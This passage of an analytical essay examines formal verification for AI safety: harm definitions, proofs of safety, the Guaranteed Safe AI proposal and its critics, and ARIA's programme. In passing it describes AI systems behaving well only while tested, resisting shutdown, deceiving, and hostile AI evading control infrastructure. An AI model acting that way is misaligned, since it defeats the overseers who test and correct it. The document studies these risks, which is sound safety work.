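The claim about understanding rests on a theorem in Young's *NP-Hard Lower Bound Complexity for Semantic Self-Verification* (2025). The theorem concerns a set of rules with n ambiguous terms, each with two listed meanings, and a list of constraints that rules out some combinations of meanings. Young proves that deciding whether any of the 2ⁿ combinations satisfies every constraint is NP-complete, by translating a standard logic problem, 3-SAT, into this one. A method that solved every case quickly would also quickly solve a very large class of other problems.

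In Young's example, "helpful" means either doing what users request or serving their best interests. "Honest" means either not stating falsehoods or actively correcting misconceptions, and "privacy" means either not sharing data or not recording conversations. There are two constraints:

- If "helpful" means doing what users request, "privacy" cannot mean not recording conversations.
- If "honest" means correcting misconceptions, "helpful" must mean serving users' best interests.

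Five of the eight combinations satisfy both. The question in the theorem is only whether at least one exists, so the answer is yes, but this does not show which of the five the rules' drafters meant. The theorem also takes the possible meanings and constraints as given, although finding them is often the hard part.

The mathematics seems sound, but Young concludes too much from it. The proof shows that one given combination can be checked quickly, so a system that already has an interpretation can easily check that it satisfies the constraints. NP-completeness concerns how the difficulty of the worst cases grows, so it implies little about a particular set of rules. Each constraint in the example involves only two terms, and fast methods exist for all problems of that kind. Young suggests that a system that answers quickly cannot have fully verified its interpretation, but developers could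 have done the check once, before anyone used the system.

Young replies that attackers look for the worst cases. This is fair if attackers' messages can add new terms and constraints, but they usually don't write the rules. Young also recommends rules that rarely depend on one another, or that let each settled meaning determine the next, because these are easier to check.

For the claim about harm, let O be the truth about whether an action is harmful and S what the specification says about it. The entropy H(O) measures how uncertain O is, and the mutual information I(O; S) measures how much of that uncertainty the specification removes. In this notation, Young's theorem is that I(O; S) < H(O) for any ambiguous concept external to the specification, with H(O) > 0. By definition,

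I(O; S) = H(O) − H(O | S)

where H(O | S) is the uncertainty that remains once S is known. The inequality therefore holds only if some uncertainty remains, and H(O) > 0 does not guarantee this. If O is a fair coin toss and S an accurate record of it, H(O) is 1 bit and S removes all of it. The data processing inequality, which Young cites, gives only "less than or equal to".

The rest must come from the assumption that harm is external to the specification, which is also central to Young's *What is Harm?* (2025). But the coin toss is external to its record too. The assumption therefore has to mean that the specification leaves some cases unsettled, which is what Young wanted to prove. That conclusion is plausible because "harm" has open texture, but the theorem adds no evidence for it.

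An incomplete specification can also be safe. Suppose 10 of 100 equally likely actions are harmful, and a rule forbids all 10, along with 20 harmless ones. The rule is safe, but it removes only about 41% of the uncertainty about whether an action is harmful. Young proposes this percentage, I(O; S)/H(O), as a measure of alignment. By that measure, a rule that permitted exactly the 10 harmful actions and forbade all others would score 100%.

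*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves a more limited result. Under certain conditions, a reward function (the score an AI system tries to maximize) must contain a great deal of information about what people value to be safe. The theorem assumes that the values of different outcomes are statistically independent, so knowing that one poisoning is bad doesn't help predict whether another is. Human values are much more regular, which should reduce the information needed.

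Economists encountered a similar problem in contracts much earlier. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares reward functions to contracts that cannot cover every state of the world, so people rely on outside institutions and norms to fill the gaps. *The Specification Trap* (2025) likewise objects only to specifications that stay fixed.

### Can anyone prove a physical machine correct?

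Philosophers have asked whether proof applies to physical machines at all. In "The Limits of Correctness" (1985), Brian Cantwell Smith recalled an alarm from October 1960, when an American early-warning system reported a Soviet missile attack because its radar in Greenland had detected the rising moon. Smith argued that every program and its specification rely on models that leave out most of the world. A proof can show that the program fits the specification but not that either fits the world, so a system that has been "proven correct" may still do something terrible.

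James Fetzer argued in "Program Verification: The Very Idea" (1988) that a proof about a running program can only be relative to premises about the machine, and that no proof can make those premises certain. Mathematicians can prove things about an algorithm because it is an abstract object, but a running program is a physical process, and people know how physical processes behave only from experience.

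Ten computer scientists replied in a joint letter that the article was "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous". They objected that people who verify programs know their proofs concern models and do not make the claim Fetzer attacked. Avra Cohn, who had worked on proofs about the Viper microprocessor, agreed in 1989 that nobody can prove a physical device correct, because a proof only relates one description to another. The logician Jon Barwise compared the dispute to the general question of how mathematics applies to the world.

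Fetzer was right that certainty is unattainable, and the defective chips in Google's data centres show that premises about hardware sometimes fail. Calculations about bridges also rest on premises that can fail, and engineers still make them. A proof from stated premises is still valuable because it identifies what to test, and Fonseca and colleagues found their bugs in such premises.

Smith's objection is harder to answer by testing. Engineers can test the assumptions they have written down, but not the ones nobody has thought of. They could have tested the warning system's computers for years without discovering that its model left out the moon.

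## Formal definitions of harm

An engineer who wants to prove that a machine harms nobody needs a formal definition of harm. Philosophers have tried to define the word for decades without agreeing, and one of them, Ben Bradley, called the notion a "Frankensteinian jumble" and argued that other notions should replace it. In 2022, two groups of computer scientists published competing formal definitions. Both compare what happened to a person with what would have happened otherwise, so they require a model of causes and effects.

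### What would have happened otherwise

A structural causal model consists of variables and equations. Background variables, such as a patient's genes, get their values from outside the model, often at random. Every other variable has an equation that calculates its value from its causes. To find out what would have happened if someone had acted differently, we keep the background variables as they were, change the action, and solve the equations again.

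Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, give the example of a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom die. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. In the model, half of all patients are robust (they recover without treatment), 40% are resistant to treatment 1, and 20% are allergic to treatment 2. These traits are independent, and they determine who survives:

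- Untreated: survives = robust
- Treatment 1: survives = robust ∨ ¬resistant
- Treatment 2: survives = ¬allergic

Treatment 1 fails only patients who are resistant and not robust, which is 0.4 × 0.5 = 20% of them, so 80% survive under either treatment. But treatment 2 kills patients who are robust and allergic and would have lived without it, while treatment 1 never kills anyone who would have lived untreated. Richens and colleagues say that doctors systematically prefer treatment 1 for this reason.

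### Shortfall against a default action

Their definition measures how far the actual outcome falls short of the outcome under a default action:

h(a, x, y) = Σ P(Y_ā = y\* | a, x, y) · max{0, U(ā, x, y\*) − U(a, x, y)}

Here a is the action, x the circumstances, y the outcome and ā the default action. Y_ā is the outcome the default action would have produced, and U measures the person's welfare. The sum runs over every possible value y\* of Y_ā. Averaging h over the possible outcomes y gives the expected harm of an action before anyone takes it. The formula for benefit is the same, with the two U terms swapped.

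If survival is worth 1, death is worth 0 and the default is no treatment, the expected harm is the probability that a patient dies who would have lived untreated:

| Option | Survival | Expected benefit | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Treatment 1 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Treatment 2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

Richens and colleagues prove that benefit minus harm equals the gain in expected welfare over the default, which is 0.3 for both treatments. A program that maximizes expected welfare therefore scores them equally. To make the program avoid harm, they subtract λ times the expected harm from each option's score, which lowers treatment 2's score to 0.8 − 0.1λ.

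"Counterfactual Harm" applies its definition of harm to a model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, fitted to trial data. Compared with the dose that gives the greatest average improvement, a lower dose reduced the expected harm by 90% and the improvement by 2%. These figures rely on the model's assumption about how the same patient would have responded to a different dose, which nobody can observe directly.

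Richens and colleagues also prove that no score based only on circumstances, actions and outcomes can reliably avoid needless harm. Two environments can have the same survival rates for every action but differ in which patients die. Such a score ranks the actions identically in both environments, even when the less harmful action differs between them. The theorem requires at least two actions besides the default, with outcomes that overlap in value. It shows that every such score fails in some possible environment, but not that a given machine will ever encounter such an environment.

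### Harm as the cause of a bad outcome

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, use a default level of welfare, d, instead of a default action. An action harms someone if two conditions hold:

- The person's welfare is below d.
- The action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

"Caused" has a technical meaning here, known as actual causation. An action counts as a cause if changing it, while holding certain other variables at their actual values, would have changed the outcome. An action can therefore be a cause even if the outcome would have been the same without it.

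In their main example, taken from Bradley, Batman dies of a heart attack, and a millisecond later a cannonball hits his body that would have killed him anyway. Let H stand for the heart attack, C for the cannonball's hit, S for death from the heart attack, K for death from the cannonball, and D for death:

S = H,  K = C ∧ ¬S,  D = S ∨ K

Without the heart attack, the cannonball would have killed Batman, so D would still be true, and a simple comparison shows no harm. But K was actually false, and if we keep it false while removing the heart attack, Batman lives. The heart attack therefore caused his death, and it harmed him if d is the welfare of being alive.

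Richens and colleagues get the same result with a more general formula that can ignore effects along chosen causal paths, such as the one through the cannonball. Beckers and colleagues object that letting the modeller choose the paths gives them too much freedom to produce the answer they want.

The definitions disagree about a case that Richens and colleagues devised in reply. An officer decides not to rescue a drowning soldier, and an enemy sharpshooter kills the soldier. If the officer had attempted a rescue, a different sharpshooter would have killed the soldier instead. The officer did no harm by the simple comparison, but he did by the rival definition, because a rescue would have succeeded if the other sharpshooter had held fire, as in fact happened. Both Batman and the soldier would have died anyway, but most people would probably say that the heart attack harmed Batman while the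 officer merely failed to help. Neither basic formula makes this distinction.

The definitions also give different figures for the two treatments. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, measure the amount of harm as

max{0, min(d, u(o′)) − u(o)}

where u(o) is the welfare of the actual outcome and u(o′) that of the alternative. If several alternatives qualify, the largest result counts. With d set at being cured, treatment 2 harms all 20% who die after it. Treatment 1 harms 16%, because treatment 2 would have saved 80% of the 20% who die. Richens and colleagues' figures are 10% and 0, since they compare each treatment only with no treatment.

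Beckers and colleagues object that if no treatment is the default, a doctor who treats nobody harms nobody. By their own definition, withholding both treatments would harm the 46% of patients who die but would have been saved by at least one treatment. The objection is fair as a point about the word "harm", but under Richens and colleagues' scoring rule, leaving everyone untreated would still not be the best choice. No treatment scores 0.5 and treatment 1 scores 0.8, whatever λ is. Even treatment 2 scores lower than no treatment only if λ is greater than 3.

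### Causal models and available actions

The figures for harm came from an invented model in which every trait was known. A real trial would report only the survival rates, which were 50% untreated and 80% with either treatment. Based on these rates alone, the share of all patients who are killed by a treatment but would have lived without it could be anywhere from 0 to 20% for either treatment. Richens and colleagues suggest using the upper limit when the true model is unknown. This is cautious, but it would assign both treatments the same harm, losing the distinction the definition was meant to capture. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) describes a way to keep the harm from a system that advises human experts below a limit chosen by the user, but this method also needs assumptions that go beyond the data.

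The model must also list the available actions. In one of Beckers and colleagues' examples, a self-driving car will hit a stationary vehicle in eight seconds, but its driver, Bob, is allowed ten seconds to take over. The car steers into a safety fence, which injures Bob less than the collision would have. The manufacturer's model contains only two actions, hitting the fence and doing nothing. Under that model, the car harmed Bob but did not "strictly" harm him, a term that excludes cases where the alternative would have been worse. Bob says he could have avoided both crashes if the car had alerted him. If the model includes alerting Bob as a third action, and he is right that he could have avoided both crashes, the car strictly harmed him.

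A formal definition of harm also depends on whose model of the world it uses. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) defines harm relative to an AI system's internal model. This helps in studying what the system expects to do, but a system with a false model could cause harm it did not expect.

### How the default changes the verdict

Both definitions use the default to separate harm from a failure to help. If Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs and then keeps them, Robin is worse off than he might have been, but hardly anyone would call this harm. Under both definitions, it is not harm if the default is that Robin gets no clubs, but it is if Robin is Batman's caddy and has received a new set every year. Similarly, Beckers and colleagues say that a customer who leaves no tip harms a waiter in the United States, but not in a European country where waiters do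 not expect tips.

Changing the default action reverses the verdict on the two treatments. If treatment 2 is the standard treatment and therefore the default, its harm is zero by definition, while treatment 1 harms the 16% of patients who die and whom treatment 2 would have saved:

| Default action | Harm of treatment 1 | Harm of treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0 | 10% |
| Treatment 2 | 16% | 0 |

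A default level of welfare, d, can have the same effect. Suppose medication keeps a patient stable, with a welfare of 0.5. Surgery cures the patient completely (welfare 1) in 90% of cases and kills them (welfare 0) in 10%. If d is 1, the expected harm is 0.45 for medication and 0.05 for surgery, so surgery is less harmful. If the patient has grown used to the medication and d is 0.5, medication does no harm and surgery still has an expected harm of 0.05. Beckers and colleagues, who use this example, give 0.5 and 0.1 for the case where d is 1, which also makes surgery less harmful. Those figures compare each outcome only with the default, but their formula also includes what the other option would have achieved.

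If the default changes with each comparison, the ranking can even become circular. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, show this with invented figures for tuberculosis, on a scale from 1 (death) to 6 (cured without side effects):

| Option | Outcomes |
|---|---|
| No treatment | 1 for one-sixth of patients, 4 for the rest |
| Strong antibiotics | 2 for half, 5 for half |
| Weak antibiotics | 3 for five-sixths, 6 for the rest |

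At least half of patients do better on strong antibiotics than untreated, and at least half do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones. Yet at least two-thirds do better untreated than on weak antibiotics. A hospital that adopted each new drug because it helped at least as many patients as it harmed would end up using weak antibiotics, which are worse for most patients than no treatment.

Sawant and Stensrud prefer to compare average welfare, which is 3.5 for all three options and can never produce a circular ranking. But average welfare also cannot distinguish a treatment that kills allergic patients from one that does not. Sawant and Stensrud's example counts how many patients are worse off but not by how much, and it changes the baseline with each new drug. If the default stays fixed, Richens and colleagues' rule gives each option a single score, so its ranking cannot be circular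 either. In medicine, however, the usual baseline is the current standard treatment, which does change.

*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies such comparisons to a series of decisions. Its "harm rate" is the share of people for whom the action that is better on average gives a worse result. This rate can be high if people respond very differently to the same action.

### Adding harms across people

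The simplest way to measure the harm of a policy that affects many people is to add up their expected harms. By this rule, a harm that one known person is certain to suffer is as bad as a one-in-a-million risk of the same harm for each of a million people, though many would judge these very differently.

The result of adding up harms across people also depends on the default chosen for each person. Beckers and colleagues imagine a hospital that could kill a healthy passer-by, Billy, and use his organs to save five dying patients. If the default for each patient is to remain ill and die, leaving Billy alone harms nobody. If the default for everyone is to survive, leaving him alone harms five people and killing him harms one, so adding the harms would favour killing him.

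One proposal is to penalize policies that harm an identifiable group much more than the average person. Billy alone could count as such a group, but in a large city, so could the five patients. Both choices would then incur the penalty, and the comparison would again be five against one. Somebody has to decide which groups to protect and how large the penalty should be.

### Intention and deception

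A safety rule might also forbid an AI system to intend harm or to deceive people. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) defines an intended effect as one that gives the agent a reason to act, meaning that if the effect were guaranteed whatever the agent did, some other action would be at least as good. When several effects together provide the reason, the agent intends all of them.

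This definition also depends on a default. Suppose a man chooses a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend over one that pays the same and pleases his parents. The money is worth 5 to him, impressing her 3, pleasing his parents 2 and working −1, so the job he takes is worth 7. If the default is not to work, he intends both to earn the money and to impress her, because he would stay at home only if both were guaranteed, which would give him 8. If the default is the other job, he intends only to impress her, because he would switch to that job if her admiration alone were guaranteed, which would give him 9.

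*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) points out that Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition lets an agent intend something it does not believe it can influence. The paper repairs the definition by considering only the situations in which the action changes the outcome. In its example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He would not light the fire if the money were guaranteed, but he would still light it if the car's destruction were guaranteed, so he does not intend to destroy the car. A rule that forbade only intended harm would therefore permit the fire. By the same definition, a robot that resists shutdown in order to fetch coffee intends to resist, because resisting is a step in its plan.

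*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) defines deception in terms of both intention and belief. One agent deceives another if it intentionally causes the other's decision, the other has a false belief, and the deceiver does not share that belief. For example, a weak defender may act strong to keep an attacker away. The defender intends to influence the attacker's decision, since it would have no reason to hide its weakness if the attacker were certain to stay away.

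For language models, the hard part is establishing what they believe. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) explains that a change of context easily alters a model's apparent beliefs, and that models often treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. A false answer may therefore be deception or acting, and the formula cannot distinguish the two. *Causality Without Causal Models* (Halpern and Pass, 2025) extends the definition of actual causation to cover beliefs. This makes it possible to state precisely that an action caused a false belief, but someone must still find out whether the belief exists.

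### Who would supply the inputs

People can define harm formally once they fix a causal model, a measure of welfare, a default and a rule for adding harms. A program can then calculate the harm, at least for small models. Applying Beckers and colleagues' definition can take time that grows exponentially with the number of variables. Richens and colleagues also note that this definition would not work for their drug model, which has a continuous range of doses.

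Scientists and engineers would have to supply the causal model for a formal definition of harm, including assumptions about individual people that no trial can test. The measure of welfare should come from the people affected, since a manufacturer may value a person's injuries differently than that person does. Legislators, courts and professional bodies already set many defaults, for example through standards of medical care and duties to rescue. A public authority would have to answer for how it adds up harms to different people. Any proposal to limit the probability that an AI system causes harm needs the same inputs. A general-purpose AI system can do many things for which no law or profession has set a default, so its developers would be choosing the default unless someone else did it first.

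## The dispute over proofs that an AI system's actions are safe

Some researchers want developers to supply formal guarantees before anyone relies on a powerful AI system. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a detailed proposal of this kind. It mentions the definition of harm by Beckers, Chockler and Halpern as one possible starting point, and Halpern is also one of the paper's 17 authors.

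Supporters of such proofs argue that tests alone cannot justify enough confidence that an AI system is safe. Testers examined ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safety precautions within a day of its release. Tests also provide little evidence about situations unlike those tested, and a system that recognizes a test could behave well only until the test ends.

### World model, specification and verifier

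Under the proposal, an AI system comes with three things:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings;
- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable;
- a verifier, which produces a proof or a limit on the probability of failure.

In Jackson's scheme, the world model is the domain knowledge K and the safety specification is the requirement R. The AI can be a neural network that nobody understands, because the verifier can check each proposed action instead of the network. A "gatekeeper" then lets through only the actions that pass.

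The guarantee is no better than the world model. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most ε in each step, and the verifier has proved the system safe for n steps. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, the system will then be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is 0.001, this bound is about 90% for 100 steps and 37% for 1,000, which is a reason to approve a system for a short time and then check again. Someone has to estimate ε from experience with the model, because the proof does not supply it.

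The proposal grades world models and specifications by how much safety each kind would provide if it worked. The two scales are separate:

| Level | World model | Safety specification |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions are hidden in the training data | None |
| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | Human judges go by intuition |
| 2 | A learned system that generates causal models, tested against scientists' own models | Ordinary language, interpreted by an AI system |
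| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully checked | Handwritten rules for a few limited properties |
| 4 | Models proved to follow from the laws of physics | Logical rules that use neural networks to recognize some human concepts |
| 5 | None; the specification holds in every possible world | Parts written by AI and checked by people |
| 6 | – | Handwritten rules for comprehensive safety |
| 7 | – | Everything people might want, in every context |

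The braking theorem for cars has a specification at level 3. If the theorem relied on a neural network to decide what counts as a pedestrian, its specification would be at level 4. A world model at level 4 is much harder to get. Deng and colleagues' derivation of the fluid equations would not be enough, because it gives no useful limit on the error for a real gas.

To model people, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest defining a set of things each person might do and requiring the proof to cover all of them. A traffic model, for example, can leave open when the driver ahead will brake. A larger set is more likely to include what people actually do, but the verifier can then prove fewer of the AI system's actions safe.

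Their eight examples vary widely in difficulty. The easiest is translating a program from one language to another. The specification requires the new program to behave like the old one and to lack certain kinds of security flaws, and the world model only has to state which inputs can occur and what an attacker can do. The others are self-driving cars, household robots, medical diagnosis, data centres, replacements for insecure software, DNA screening and stabilizing the climate. Medical diagnosis would need a model of the human body, which nobody has, and an AI system stabilizing the climate would have to protect "the health of the ecosystem", which nobody has formally defined.

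### Weighing many candidate models

Yoshua Bengio, one of the 17 authors, has proposed a program that would keep many theories about the world instead of trusting a single world model. It would give each theory a probability based on the data and limit the probability of harm across all of them.

Suppose three theories of how a drug works have probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%, and imply that a certain dose has a 0.1%, 1% and 50% risk of causing serious harm, respectively. The average risk, weighted by the probability of each theory, is 0.68%, mainly because of the least probable theory. A rule that allowed a risk of at most 0.5% would permit the dose under the most probable theory but forbid it under the weighted average.

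Calculating these probabilities exactly is usually impractical, so Bengio would train neural networks to estimate them. He expects the estimates to approach the correct values with more training. Dalrymple and colleagues also want people to be able to read the theories. The method is more cautious than relying on one model, but it cannot detect a danger that none of its theories predicts. Each theory also needs a definition of harm.

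### Proof as the only route to control

A year earlier, the physicist Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro had made a stronger claim in *Provably safe systems* (2023), that proof is the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at practically any task. Even an extremely intelligent system cannot prove a false theorem, and a small program can check a proof using little computing power, regardless of who found it or why. If no proof of safety exists, they expect hostile AI systems to find and exploit the weaknesses.

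They want hardware to enforce the proofs. A chip would run only programs that carry a proof that they meet the chip's specification. To stop a terrorist from using AI to make and spread a virus, they would require a proof of safety before design software, data centres, chip factories, DNA synthesis machines or drones could operate. They expect the most powerful programs in such a world to be ordinary code with proofs rather than neural networks. AI would discover useful methods and rewrite them in this form, while people kept control of the specifications.

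An intelligent attacker cannot make a false theorem true, as Tegmark and Omohundro point out, but can look for a false assumption in the proof. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have already broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physics of the hardware. The specification may also miss something. Tegmark and Omohundro consider it easy to specify that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials, but an intruder with a stolen password would meet that requirement.

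### Dickson's objections

Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) replied to both papers. His basic objection is that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of rules from which to prove things about the world. Nor can anyone model social systems precisely. Carroll argues that the laws of everyday matter are known, which answers part of this objection but doesn't provide a usable model of a cell or an election.

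Dickson's example is the rover Perseverance, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used a formal tool to rule out failures caused by bugs in the landing software, but nobody proved that the rover would land. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes roughly 20% of the risk to software, so perfect software would still leave about 80% of it. Engineers predict how often bridges or drones will fail, but they call these predictions estimates. Dalrymple and colleagues point to the safety of modern bridges as a model for AI, yet bridges became safe without proofs of this kind.

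The DNA example is meant to show how complex the necessary models would be. Dickson argues that proving a new virus harmless would require simulating it in a human body for years, and compares this with the 20-minute simulation of the minimal bacterial cell. The later simulation of a full cell cycle hardly changes the comparison, because a human body has about 36 trillion cells.

A commenter on Dickson's post called this objection unfair, because the proposal was to check narrower questions. Dickson and the commenter are both partly right, since Dalrymple and colleagues propose two things. One is a machine that provably cannot make certain listed pathogens. This needs no model of the body, but it offers no protection against unlisted pathogens. The other, to which Dickson's objection fully applies, is an AI system that verifies, for any given sequence, that the risk of harmful uses stays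 below a set limit.

Even a perfect model of the body would need data about an actual body to start from. In 2024 researchers at Google finished mapping about a millionth of a human brain, which took 1.4 million gigabytes of data, and at that rate a whole brain would take a million times as much. Dickson complains that Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge the problem only in a footnote and offer no solution. The footnote does suggest estimating the missing facts from data and allowing for uncertainty, but the guarantee would then apply to an estimate of the body rather than to the actual body.

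Misinformation is a social example. A chatbot's answer might end up in a speech, a private email or a post that millions of people read, so the modeller does not know whose mind to model. A genuine photograph can also mislead when someone shows it out of context, so a rule against false statements would not prevent all misinformation.

Tegmark and Omohundro expect AI to help overcome such difficulties. Dickson accepts that AI will help to find proofs, but doubts that it will help much with models and specifications before superintelligence arrives, when it would be too late. That now looks too pessimistic for systems that people have designed. For example, an AI model has largely translated the manual for x86 processors into a formal description. This example doesn't extend to biology, which has no manual to translate.

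Dickson's last objection is that a buyer cannot tell whether a proof describes the machine they bought. The machine might have a manufacturing defect or a hidden back door, and a person who uses a chatbot over the internet cannot inspect it at all. Guarantees would therefore require constant physical inspections. Supporters have since acknowledged the difficulty, and Ammann lists as an open problem how to give someone who receives a proof good reason to believe it concerns the system in question.

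### Omohundro's narrower aim

Omohundro denies having claimed that formal methods can guarantee every safety property someone might want. In the discussion of Dickson's post, Omohundro said the aim was to protect infrastructure from attacks by AI. Omohundro wants engineers to design systems so that a specified class of attackers provably cannot break specified rules, for example by obtaining a secret key. Provably secure chips could also limit an AI system's computing power and control whether it can copy itself.

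This aim avoids several of Dickson's objections. Engineers write the rules of a computer system, so they don't have to discover them as biologists do. They can also set its starting state. If DNA synthesis machines accept only signed orders, nobody has to simulate a human body, although the people who sign must still judge each sequence.

Another objection is that a proof about a chip's design does not show that a particular chip matches it. Omohundro also wants social institutions that resist manipulation, which would need a model of people. Secure infrastructure also does not control what an AI system does elsewhere. One participant in the discussion pointed out that a hostile AGI could build its own machines in a hidden place. Omohundro called this problem potentially huge and said that the long-term plan requires all AI systems to run on a single proven infrastructure. The period before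 that infrastructure exists would be the most dangerous.

In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro wrote that people who want to be sure their AGI never lies or invents bioweapons should run only versions that provably obey those rules. Protecting passwords and keys is a narrower aim that does not require a definition of lying. It is useful, but it falls short of the control they promised.

### Moving the problem into the world model

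Zac Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a widely used tool for testing software. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds supports formal verification as one method among several but objects to exaggerated claims about it.

One objection is that AI models are far too large to verify. Even a small one has billions of numbers, and computers store them only approximately. In double-precision arithmetic, adding 1 to 10¹⁶ gives 10¹⁶, so a proof that assumes x + 1 is always greater than x would be wrong about the program. Dalrymple and colleagues can reply that the verifier may check actions instead of the network, although it needs a world model to do so.

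Hatfield-Dodds argues that a developer now just has to show that the world model matches the world closely enough, instead of showing that the AI is safe. Hatfield-Dodds would prefer direct work on threat modelling, which means listing what could go wrong and why it would or wouldn't happen. Replying to Omohundro (2024) in *Request for areas of confusion about AI safety and formal physics*, Jobst Heitzig similarly asked what the guarantee guarantees, since every model is somewhat wrong. Heitzig also suggested planning for something like the worst case instead of relying on probabilities. For the drug above, that would mean treating the risk as 50%, and a system that was always this cautious might do very little.

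In the best answer, Dalrymple and colleagues argue that every strategy for making AI safe depends on beliefs about the world that may be wrong, and that a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit. A regulator can then challenge them, and a monitor can compare them with what happens. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* adds that the AI could hand control over to a trusted backup system if observations contradict the model.

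This answers the charge that the framework achieves nothing, but it doesn't settle where to direct effort. A written threat model also makes its assumptions explicit, but with a formal model, a computer can check whether the conclusion follows in every case the model covers. This is very useful when the model is good, as it can be for software, but if the model leaves out something important, the proof may give people too much confidence.

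Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if AI can plan reliably enough to endanger humanity, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This argument is less convincing, because such an AI needs only one plan that works, while a safety proof has to cover everything that might go wrong. The AI's knowledge might also be stored in a neural network, where a regulator couldn't read the assumptions.

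### ARIA's change of course

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government funder of ambitious research, runs a programme on guaranteed safe AI called Safeguarded AI. ARIA's *Funded projects* puts the programme's budget at £59 million. When it began in 2024 under David Dalrymple, the programme aimed to show that AI could do valuable work in areas such as energy under mathematical guarantees, and to help build agreement that powerful AI should act only through gatekeepers. ARIA (2025) planned to give £18 million to a single organization for the machine learning this required.

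ARIA dropped that grant in November 2025. Dalrymple says in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every leading AI model of the previous year had been more capable than expected, and that general-purpose models would probably soon have many of the abilities the grant was supposed to develop. Dalrymple also thought it more likely than not that ARIA would have rejected all the applicants.

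Ammann, who has since succeeded Dalrymple as director, set out the new plan in May 2026. The £18 million goes to open-source tools that let large numbers of AI agents write and check formal models and proofs. Ammann says the plan changed because AI has advanced faster than expected and international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely to come in time. The programme therefore aims to make society more resilient. It also cancelled a planned second round of projects on physical systems. According to Ammann's programme page, ARIA had hoped high-risk AI might not become openly available, but this hope proved false.

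None of these reasons shows that the physical world cannot be specified, and the plan still lists power grids, transport and medical devices as later targets. But it starts with cybersecurity, where Dickson's objections are weakest, so the programme will not soon show whether the more ambitious examples are possible.

Ammann's £20 million call for cybersecurity projects explains why software is a good place to start. A purely digital attack, which only sends bits through wires, succeeds by making code do something its designers did not intend. If engineers specify everything the code may do and prove that it does nothing else, the attacker has no flaw to exploit. The proof does not cover attacks that deceive employees, tamper with suppliers or measure a chip's physical signals. The call estimates that purely digital attacks cause 30–40% of the cost of cybercrime, so most of the cost would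 remain even if the projects succeeded completely.

The call also acknowledges that a specification may be incomplete and that its assumptions may not hold in use. Projects therefore run in eight-week cycles. A team builds and verifies a component for six weeks, an independent group tries to break it for one week, and the team spends the last week reviewing the results and choosing the next target. By late 2026, ARIA was funding eight projects, on subjects from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android devices.

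For scientific models, such as those of the climate, epidemics and the economy, Ammann suggests that it may be necessary to verify consistency instead of correctness. A computer could check that the parts of a model do not contradict one another. This can be useful. The whole-cell model of *E. coli*, for example, revealed that published measurements could not all be right. But a consistent model can still be wrong, and a safety guarantee needs a model that is close enough to the truth.

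### Where the two sides agree

The two sides largely agreed about the value of proofs for software. Hatfield-Dodds welcomes AI tools that produce verified programs, but does not think they can replace other work on safety. Ordinary software may never match neural networks at what they do best, and anyone can turn a tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and passing the answers to a robot.

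Since 2024, proofs have rapidly become easier to produce. Tegmark (2025), in *Provably Safe AI*, reported that AI models could write verified programs for 82% of tasks in the language Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. The models were given the specification in each case, so these figures measure the ability to prove rather than to decide what to prove. The same is largely true of Anthropic's proofs for 123 libraries a year later.

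Ammann writes in *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (2026) that a proof is only as strong as its specification and assumptions, and that getting these right for a real system remains hard. Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds made much the same point in 2024. Both sides now expect people to spend less time on proofs and more on checking the specifications and assumptions behind them.

Researchers still disagree about how far specifications can be checked. Dalrymple and colleagues expect AI to help by proposing specifications, criticizing them and finding cases in which two versions differ. Vernie and Grabmair have since found such cases for specifications of EU law, but a lawyer still had to decide which version was right. Researchers could settle such questions about the AI-written description of x86 by testing real chips, but nobody can check a model of how new viruses affect people by infecting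 thousands of people with each one.
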